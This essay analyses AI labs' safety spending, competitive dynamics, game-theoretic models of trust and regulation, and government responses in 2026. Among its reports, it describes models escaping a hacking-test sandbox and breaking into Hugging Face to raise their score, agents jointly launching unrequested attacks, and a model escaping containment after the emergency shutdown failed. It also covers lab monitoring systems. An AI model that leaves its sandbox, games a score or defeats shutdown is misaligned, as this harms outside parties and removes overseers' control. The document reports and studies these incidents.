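Customers can also reward safety by refusing to use AI they don't trust. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators who each imitate the more successful members of their own group. Making AI safe lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5. Skipping safety lowers it by 1.5 if the developer meets both a trusting user and an effective regulator. Safety is therefore the better choice if the developer expects that combination more than a third of the time.

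Keeping regulators effective is difficult. In the basic version of the model, enforcement costs them money and brings them nothing, so they stop enforcing and developers stop taking precautions, however large the penalty. If the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers, they start enforcing again and developers become safer. But regulators then have nobody to catch, so they relax enforcement and unsafe development returns. This balancing loop can cycle indefinitely.

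Users can break the cycle by adopting AI only when its regulator has a good reputation. In the model, regulators receive funding of 4 when a user adopts AI, so they have a reason to protect their reputation even after every developer is safe. This works if enforcement costs 0.5 but not if it costs 5. At the higher cost, conditional trust can also stop people from using AI that would have benefited them despite its flaws.

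*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its model, users and developers interact for ten rounds, and each check costs the user a small amount. A developer earns 4 from each round of use, pays 0.5 for safety and faces a fine of 0.1 for being unsafe. A user who checks every round will leave after one unsafe round, so an unsafe developer earns an average of only 0.39 per round from that user, while a safe one earns 3.5. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks. If everyone adopts AI at first, safety is worthwhile for developers as long as more than about 11 percent of users check every round.

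Users who check whether developers are safe protect everyone else, but they pay for the checking. Once developers are safe, users who never check do better, and others copy them. In simulations by Bashir and colleagues, developers stay safe if checking costs little. If it costs 0.5 per round, safety and checking rise and fall in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stop checking, developers exploit them, and most users eventually give up on AI. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI requires fines larger than the cost of safety, as well as checks that users can afford at least occasionally.

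The travel agency fits these models well, since it can test whether its chatbot reveals bookings and will suffer if it does. It has much less reason to check whether the lab's next AI model might escape and attack strangers, because that risk doesn't make the current one less useful to the agency. In the model, users keep adopting unsafe AI that benefits them, and developers keep supplying it unless the fine exceeds the cost of safety. Users' distrust therefore does little to protect outsiders.

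Journalists and other commentators could do some of the checking. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators who either investigate or guess. If users follow their advice, investigating pays when

cost of investigating < chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

If a guess is wrong a quarter of the time and the reward and penalty are both 2, a commentator will investigate as long as doing so lowers their payoff by less than 1. If users ignore the advice, the commentator never gains by investigating. In the model, a wrong recommendation always damages the commentator's reputation. That assumption is plausible for data leaks, which people soon notice, but a false assurance about a rare catastrophe could go uncorrected for years.

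There is still little evidence that people behave as these models assume. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play user, developer and regulator. In single-round games, making trust depend on the regulator's reputation increased trust and safe development when GPT-4o played all three roles, but produced little trust when Mistral Large did. These results may reflect how the two language models behave more than how human users do. Alalawi and colleagues call for real-world tests of their predictions.

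### The race to the top

Employees may care about dangers that customers won't pay to prevent. An engineer can turn down a job at a lab that seems likely to endanger strangers, even if its products are excellent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies partly on this to explain how one lab can make its competitors safer. His argument has four premises:

1. A lab adopts a responsible practice that its rivals lack.
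2. Some candidates choose that lab because of the practice.
3. The rivals find out why they lost those candidates.
4. They want such candidates enough to adopt the practice themselves.

Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of a particular practice. He asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice, and that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that a lab publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk can help society oversee the whole industry.

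In terms of the two-lab example, Amodei claims that b is positive and that a safety-minded lab can push safety investment up. He accepts that commercial competition also pushes it down, and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract this.

Amodei also admits that the strategy has a drawback. Staying ahead gives a lab more influence over its rivals, but it also speeds up the whole field. Suppose copying increases the industry's yearly safety work by 25 percent. If the lab's lead also leaves the industry 20 percent less time before dangerous systems arrive, the two effects cancel out. With any greater acceleration, labs would do less safety work in total before then. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, but that judgement depends on both what competitors have copied and how much Anthropic has accelerated them.

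The weakest step in this loop is from candidates' interest in safety to labs spending money and time on it. A candidate can read a lab's safety policy before accepting a job, but can't easily find out how much computing power the lab gives to safety research or whether managers shorten tests before a deadline. A rival can therefore win back recruits by publishing a similar policy and changing little else. Candidates with friends at the lab might find this out, and employees who joined because of a policy may object if managers ignore it. Recruitment could also make rivals less cautious, because if the most safety-minded engineers all go to one lab, fewer remain at the others to argue for caution.

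Amodei also has a stake in the argument, because he runs Anthropic and is defending its strategy. The argument gives the lab a public-spirited reason to stay near the front. His account of rivals' reactions is partly second-hand, from people who chose Anthropic, and a recruiter who has just lost a candidate may express interest in almost anything the candidate mentions.

### Evidence that labs copy each other

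Published safety frameworks are the most visible possible case. In September 2023, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, and all three documents link safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

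However, the labs had other reasons to publish. The British government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic may have made it easier for governments to ask by showing what such a document could look like, but its influence would then have come through government pressure rather than through other labs losing recruits.

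Copying a safety framework is weaker evidence than copying an expensive practice. Within months of publishing its framework, OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which Trout describes as its only team dedicated to keeping future superhuman systems safe and controllable. Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause suggests that even the lab that set the example may not keep its most costly promises.

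A newer case involves embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. In autumn 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for other labs. The White House Accord called for similar steps across the industry, so any rivals that now admit evaluators may be responding to the government rather than to Anthropic.

A convincing case of copying would involve a practice that takes money or time and that no government had requested. Rivals would adopt it soon after the first lab did, without a shared accident to explain the timing. Their internal records would show managers discussing the job candidates or customers they had lost. Comparing rivals that recruit from the same pool of engineers as the first lab with rivals that hire elsewhere would also help. If Amodei's argument is right, those that share the pool will copy sooner.

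In the travel agency's case, researchers could then check whether data leaks became rarer at the labs that copied. They can't count catastrophes in the same way, so they would have to measure precautions instead, such as how long outside evaluators had to test a model and whether the lab ever delayed a release because of what the evaluators found.

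## What AI labs spend on safety and how they respond to rivals and incidents

Public data on AI labs' safety precautions is scarce, and most of it dates from the second half of 2026. A few figures measure the level of precaution, such as the share of compute a lab used for safety in a particular week. The rest of the evidence shows how labs responded after a rival acted or something went wrong. The models mostly predict these responses, but levels also matter because a lab that uses 6 percent of its compute for safety has much less room to cut than one that uses 25 percent.

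### Shares of different totals

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the most detailed figure, an estimate that safety took about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute in one week of July. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the estimate excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as compute for safety classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for danger. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate conservative. It adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor guide to the company's whole safety effort.

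The rule for mixed work could matter a great deal. If a tenth of the other 94 percent served both safety and capabilities, counting it as safety would raise the share from 6 to about 15 percent without any change in the research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expect companies to reframe their work this way once a law or a pledge limits compute for capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else, and Anthropic's rule also errs toward counting work as capability research.

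A lab's reported safety share also depends on which total it uses and what it counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of what a lab might disclose. Capability research takes 64 percent of the lab's compute, other research 4 percent, serving customers 19 percent and safety classifiers 4 percent, and most of the remainder is idle. If all of the other research is safety research, the lab could truthfully report a safety share of 4 percent (of all compute), 6 percent (of research compute) or 8 percent (of all compute, counting the classifiers as safety).

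Gan's race model uses the first of these measures. Its labs give 5 percent of all their compute to safety and 50 percent to capability research, so their safety share would be 9 percent on Anthropic's measure. Anthropic's 6 percent is about a third lower, although Gan's definition of safety research may be wider.

Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, that news outlets have interpreted differently. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carries out, which would mean that safety makes up a larger share of Anthropic's automated research than of its other research. EconoTimes reports it as the share of research compute that AI-driven research uses, in which case it doesn't measure safety research.

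*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) explains that OpenAI's figure of about 20 percent is the compute used for monitoring relative to the inference compute being monitored, which is the compute models use while they run. The figure varies considerably from one training run or test to another. If the monitored work used 30 percent of OpenAI's research compute, monitoring would add 6 percent to the research total. That would match Anthropic's figure, but Anthropic uses the compute for research that may protect later models, while OpenAI uses it to guard the models it is running now.

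OpenAI had used the same figure in July 2023, when it promised its new superalignment team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years.

| Figure | What it pays for | Total it refers to | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety research, without mixed work or classifiers | Compute for AI research and development | One week in July 2026 |
| OpenAI, 20% | Monitoring of the riskiest training and tests | Inference compute under monitoring | Since August 2026 |
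| OpenAI, 20% (a pledge) | One alignment team | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years from 2023 |

No comparable share appears to be public for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic treats its numbers as prototypes and says comparing labs would require common methods and independent checks.

### What the spending buys

Anthropic has also published some results of its monitoring. In August 2026 its real-time system checked more than a billion actions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. These numbers are a more direct measure of safety than a share of compute, but they are hard to interpret. A low block rate may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses actions it should block.

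Expert grading avoids some of these problems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, publishes a safety index twice a year. Seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Anthropic came first in five of the six areas. But AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the whole industry did badly on threats to human existence, so first place doesn't mean Anthropic's precautions are adequate.

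The index includes transparency, governance and safety frameworks, so a company could raise its grade by publishing a better policy while spending less on safety research, or lower it by being secretive about a large programme. A ranking would also stay the same if every company weakened its precautions equally, as in a race to the bottom. The trend in each company's commitments is more informative here. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered a third-party review, probably the same index, which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Krishan mentions reversals on military use and on other limits that the companies once called red lines.

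### A pledge and a testing schedule

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had not kept its 2023 promise. People familiar with the team said that it never received the promised 20 percent and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

The promise was for a fixed amount of compute, and a pledge of this kind protects the level of safety investment but lets its share of the total shrink. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised amount would soon have been a small share of its compute. If the company's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be little more than 1 percent of the total two years later.

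Testing time seems to have fallen as well. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for some earlier ones. People involved blamed the pressure to release before competitors. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both explanations could be true, since a company under pressure has more reason to automate. Separating them would require knowing which tests OpenAI had dropped and which it had sped up.

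These two cases fit the prediction that competition reduces investment in safety, but neither is strong evidence for it. The testers did at least cite rivals as the reason. OpenAI could equally have refused the requests for compute because people there disagreed about whether the team's work was useful.

### Reaction functions in writing

Labs have also stated in advance how a rival's behaviour could change their own. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer.

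The clause gives OpenAI a reaction function with a kink at its normal safeguard standard. On a scale where that standard is 100, the clause changes nothing if a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards at 120. If the rival's safeguards are at 40, OpenAI may choose any level from just above 40 up to 100. In the two-lab example, b is zero when a rival goes above the standard and can be as high as 1 when a rival falls below it. The clause could therefore help cuts in safeguards spread, but it has no effect on improvements.

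Two labs with the same clause and the same standard could not start a race to the bottom, because neither may lower its safety requirements first. A third lab without such a rule could lead both to lower theirs. The least careful developer of a dangerous system would then determine how far the others could go, even if most labs were careful. The condition about overall risk should limit how far requirements fall, although OpenAI decides for itself whether that condition is met. OpenAI must announce any adjustment, so outsiders should at least be able to see when it uses the clause. The company began a wider rethink of its safety rules in the summer of 2026, so the wording may change.

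Google DeepMind took a more symmetrical position in its 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If every lab followed that rule, none would adopt the measures if they expected the others to hold back, but all could if they expected the others to go ahead.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy started out much closer to b = 0. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, as saying that the original idea was for Anthropic to stop building its tools if it believed it could no longer control them. That promise did not depend on rivals' behaviour. A footnote in the October 2024 version then allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had already reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection.

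In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. TIME, which saw the new policy, reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

The condition about leading makes some sense, since a worried lab in Fudenberg and Koh's model also slows down only while it is ahead. But when labs are close together, it is hard to tell which is ahead, and two worried labs that each believed the other was leading would not slow down.

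Anthropic's promise to match rivals is weaker than it may seem, because two labs that simply copy each other's safety level can both stay at 5 percent or both stay at 25 percent. Only surpassing rivals pushes the level up, and the policy lets Anthropic choose between matching and surpassing them.

Anthropic has continued to revise its policy, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. New evidence can justify moving a threshold in either direction, but frequent changes make it harder to tell whether a standard is fixed or follows the lab's own progress, as eroding goals do in system dynamics models.

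### The July break-in and the staff letter

Incidents gave labs a different reason to change course. In June 2026, before the most serious incident, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let labs pause together. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports Anthropic's warning that a lab slowing down alone could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going. Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier to take part.

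The following month, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21. The models entered the systems of at least two outside companies while trying to get a higher score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. 刘 notes that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models in the same month. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

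Both labs therefore disclosed what had happened. Disclosure makes lawsuits and regulation more likely, but it doesn't slow a lab down or fund any safety research.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a staff letter calling for an international effort on pacing, appeared at the end of July and soon had more than 1,200 signatures, including some from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

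Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but the letter is also compatible with a trust dilemma, in which each lab would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. Reliable monitoring might be enough to make a pacing agreement work in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement also needs penalties.

The letter is weak evidence that labs respond to each other. Employees signed it as individuals, and it called for government action. Altman's support did not commit OpenAI to anything that would slow it down.

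### OpenAI slows and Anthropic declines

OpenAI first paused training for two weeks in August, using the time to harden its research systems and have people attack them as a test. It then kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs and evaluations went ahead to test the safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI is paying for the new monitoring itself instead of charging customers. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources towards safety. According to 刘, one of OpenAI's targets is to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity.

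The pause was limited. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would delay later releases. Customers might never notice such a pause, and competitors would benefit from it only later.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to slow down. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a strong competitor in second place is the most likely to cut safety. OpenAI had fallen behind in revenue and still slowed down somewhat, which counts against that prediction, although a company can be behind in revenue without being behind in capability.

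A less flattering explanation for OpenAI's pause is that its training runs were going badly. 刘 reports that some people online wondered whether safety pauses could become a standard way for labs to explain disappointing runs. Outsiders could not tell the two kinds of pause apart, or check that OpenAI's systems had met the new standards. OpenAI promised a technical report on what it had learned, but a better test would be to let independent evaluators see how the stopped runs were performing when OpenAI halted them.

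When the other leading lab paused, Anthropic's first reaction, according to Constantin, was that it had no need to slow down. This was the most direct test of whether one lab would match another's pause, and Anthropic initially did not. The pause it disclosed about two weeks later followed its own incidents.

### Endorsements in September

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down for two reasons. AI progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. And the agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked together on attacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

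Amodei also argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. If they did, an accident at one lab would raise the value of *a* in the two-lab equations at every lab.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would first admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would finally try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He wrote that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

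Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, backed the call within a day, according to a SiliconANGLE report that Wheatley links to. But the coordinated part of the plan depended on governments, so a lab could endorse it without changing what it did. Giving evaluators access would have been a better sign of commitment, because any lab could do that alone. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had since begun working with such evaluators. Anthropic also published its figures on compute and automation five days after the September essay, along with the methods, so that other labs could produce the same measurements.

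Critics have questioned Anthropic's motive for calling for a slowdown. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the company made the call while hurrying towards a stock market listing, which led outside observers to connect its safety advocacy with its valuation. The timing alone is weak evidence of its motive, because a company can sincerely hold a view that also helps its share price. Whether Anthropic gave up anything its investors valued would be better evidence.

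OpenAI had another accident on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, the emergency shutdown failed, and the company again paused training of its most powerful models.

This second pause supports the idea of a balancing loop inside the company, in which trouble leads to caution. It also shows a weakness in that loop, because the hardened systems and extra monitoring that OpenAI had announced only about five weeks earlier did not contain this model. Two weeks of forgone training and a large monitoring bill are real safety investments, but heavy spending on precautions doesn't guarantee that they work.

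### A delay without an accident

In the autumn, Anthropic took its most expensive known step, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. The company was ready to extend it, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wrote that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

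Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect is smaller in Gan's race model, where falling six weeks behind two rivals that are level with each other lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 31 percent. Gan inferred how much a head start matters from an assumed race, so Amodei could be right about the real one.

How much the delay slows Anthropic down depends on what its researchers do in the meantime. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns that postponing training runs without slowing algorithm research creates a "software overhang", a store of unused improvements. If better algorithms quadrupled the value of the same compute each year, a run that started six weeks late would get about 17 percent more out of its compute, which would recover part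 of the lost time. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new model in capability research should reduce this effect a little.

Lifland also thinks the delay is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter than that. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz says even Anthropic's precautions are far too weak for their influence on rivals to justify a faster race.

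Anthropic's delay is better evidence of sincere concern than the September essay. The delay began in the month of the company's stock market debut, when bad news about the next model would have been especially unwelcome. It doesn't look like a response to OpenAI, whose pauses had come two and three months earlier. The clearest reading is that Anthropic had raised its own standard, as Amodei says, though he is not a neutral source.

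By early December OpenAI had also said it wanted to pace, which Mowshowitz discusses, but a few days was only enough time for a statement. The real test will be whether OpenAI or Google postpones a training run in the first months of 2027 without having had an accident of its own.

The costly steps mostly followed a lab's own accidents or decisions. When labs reacted to rivals, they did so in statements. This points to changes in a more than to a large b, at least for increases in safety investment. For cuts, some of the evidence for a positive b comes from written policies that allow weaker safeguards when a rival is careless. If this asymmetry is real, good examples will spread more slowly than bad ones. But the record covers two labs over five months, and both had accidents in July, so one clear case of a lab matching its rival could overturn this reading.

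### Three explanations for low spending

If 6 percent is too little, the explanation under most of the models would be competition, but there are at least two others. Managers may doubt that the danger is as great as their public statements imply, or they may take it seriously but lack good projects to spend the compute on. A rule that applies to every lab helps with competition, better evidence of danger helps with doubt, and more researchers and time help with a shortage of projects.

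Several observations could tell them apart.

| Observation | Competition | Doubt about the danger | Too few useful projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for more safety compute | Managers refuse requests they think worthwhile | Managers refuse them as unnecessary | Managers approve most of them |
| Managers' private estimates of the risk | High | Low | High |
| A common rule slows every lab | The safety share rises | Little change | Little change at first |
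| A serious accident at the lab | A rise that fades unless rivals slow down too | A lasting rise | More hiring, but little extra compute |
| The lab gains a long lead | The safety share rises | No change | No change |

Filling in the row on private estimates requires internal documents, because public statements are unreliable. A chief executive may exaggerate the danger to seem responsible or to make the product look powerful, or may play it down to reassure customers. Amodei's and Altman's statements in 2026 make it less likely that lab leaders simply don't believe in the danger, but the managers who allocate compute each week may still think differently.

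A shortage of safety projects probably mattered more in the past. Amodei wrote in September that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He described current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, there is now plenty of safety research to do, and a low share for safety is harder to justify. But Anthropic has said that safety research needs relatively little compute. If so, a lab could fund every good project and still report a small percentage. OpenAI's alignment team reportedly requested compute that it did not get, which suggests that even in 2023 and 2024 some researchers had more ideas than they had the compute to test.

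The evidence for competition as the explanation comes largely from the labs and their staff. The letter's signatories blamed competition directly. Anthropic said it would expect its measurements to change if labs coordinated on pacing, which implies that the present numbers partly reflect the lack of coordination. Both have an interest in this explanation because it shifts responsibility from individual companies to the industry.

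The causes can also reinforce each other. A lab that cuts safety research because of competition trains fewer safety researchers, and a few years later it has fewer good projects to fund. It also searches less for dangers, so its managers see less reason to worry. An observer at that point would find a real shortage of projects and real doubt about the danger, and could easily miss that competition had caused both.

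If Anthropic repeated its one-week estimate in December or January, the result would show where the compute set aside for pretraining had gone during the delay. A higher safety share would suggest that useful safety projects had lacked compute. If the compute had gone to customers or smaller capability experiments, either useful safety projects were scarce or managers preferred other uses. The record of refused requests would help show which.

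Outsiders would need to be able to trust the numbers. Lifland says an auditor has to confirm that the company is using its visible compute as it claims and is not using hidden compute for something else. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could do the compute check that the company dropped from METR's assessment, and rivals could let the same evaluators assess them using the same definitions.

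## How governments have responded and what the models say about their rules

A lab that has an accident may slow down for a few weeks while its rivals carry on. Governments can make the accident affect every lab when it worries the public and politicians respond with a rule. This feedback loop is balancing if the rule reduces what labs gain from moving fast, but if that gain stays the same, labs can obey the rule in full and race just as hard.

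A rule can change what outsiders know about a lab, how much the lab loses by acting unsafely, or how fast all labs may develop AI. In 2025 and 2026, governments focused mostly on what outsiders know about labs.

### Disclosure laws that came before the accidents

California passed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI, in 2025. New York passed the RAISE Act the same year, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in early 2026. Anthropic supported all three. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. If developers had to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, lawmakers could use that evidence to write better laws later.

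California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which is small for companies of this size. OpenAI earned that much about every twenty minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The law therefore works mainly through how customers, insurers, voters and rivals respond to the information developers disclose.

In the two-lab example, publishing safety practices probably raises b, the strength of each lab's response to the other. This could help or hurt safety. If one lab publishes a weaker safety policy and loses nothing by it, its rivals learn that they can do the same.

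The federal government relied on voluntary cooperation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the June executive order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set this period at 90 days.

Amodei wanted binding rules by then, and thought early government action was at least a year behind the technology. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which need official approval before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block any model that failed.

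Both the order and the proposal focus on release, but the July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. The proposal also soon became outdated in another way. In June, Amodei thought it was too early for rules much stricter than those for aircraft, but by September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

### Ten weeks from the break-in to an accord

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. President Trump at first called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported on his September 14 remarks. On September 29, he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

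The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

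The summer's incidents clearly influenced the accord's text. Under the accord, companies should make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. By then, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of this kind, including four from Anthropic. The accord's first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to accidents that a check before release would miss.

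The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves legislation for later, with the line that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Amodei, one of the signatories, as saying on the day of the accord that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

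The deadlines came in December, after the administration's AI task force met the six companies (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled the standards for the controls they have to assess.

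Americans seem to want slower AI development, which the accord doesn't mention. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. Trump's position remained unclear. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

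Other governments went further or tried to. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

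| Measure | Binding on labs? | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| State transparency laws, 2025–26 | Yes | Information |
| Executive order, June 2026 | No | Information before release |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Information and internal precautions |
| California's lawsuit, November 2026 | If the court agrees | Cost of unsafe conduct |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Undecided | Mostly information |

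None of these measures limits speed for every lab.

### What a lawsuit can change

The lawsuit is the only measure in the table that could make an unsafe lab pay for harm to strangers. Customers and ordinary insurance don't do this well. The lawsuit is also relevant to Tan's model, which implies that a serious but survivable accident slows the race only if it leads to new liability or profit-sharing.

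A penalty deters a lab only if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds what the lab gains by skipping precautions. In the evolutionary race described earlier, that gain is 1.4 a round, so a lab with a 10 percent chance of paying a penalty is deterred only if the penalty exceeds 14. Courts usually base compensation on the damage done, so a lab that often escapes punishment pays less on average than the harm it causes. Courts also can't collect more than the lab owns, and they act after the harm is done.

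Within those limits, liability can substantially reduce risk. In Gan's scenario, making each lab account for the full hazard it adds lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 33 percent, even though the labs still compete for the prize. A single lawsuit against one company falls far short of making every lab do this, but it could still affect the others, because their lawyers will read the judgment.

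### Audits that leave the prize alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan applies the race model to the accord and concludes that it won't slow the labs down. The accord leaves each lab free to choose how much compute goes to capability research, so speeding up is as rewarding as before. Making the four layers legally binding wouldn't change that incentive.

Audits could still lower the risk if they got labs to do more safety work or to do it better. If every lab doubled its safety share from 5 to 10 percent of compute, the risk would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent. The next table shows what happens if safety research becomes more productive instead.

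| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs kept their speed | Share of compute labs then choose for capability research | Risk after they speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Even if an audit doubled the productivity of safety research, which would be a remarkable achievement, the risk would still be 44 percent. These numbers depend on all the guesses in Gan's scenario, so the exact levels are less useful than the pattern, which is that labs use part of any safety gain to move faster.

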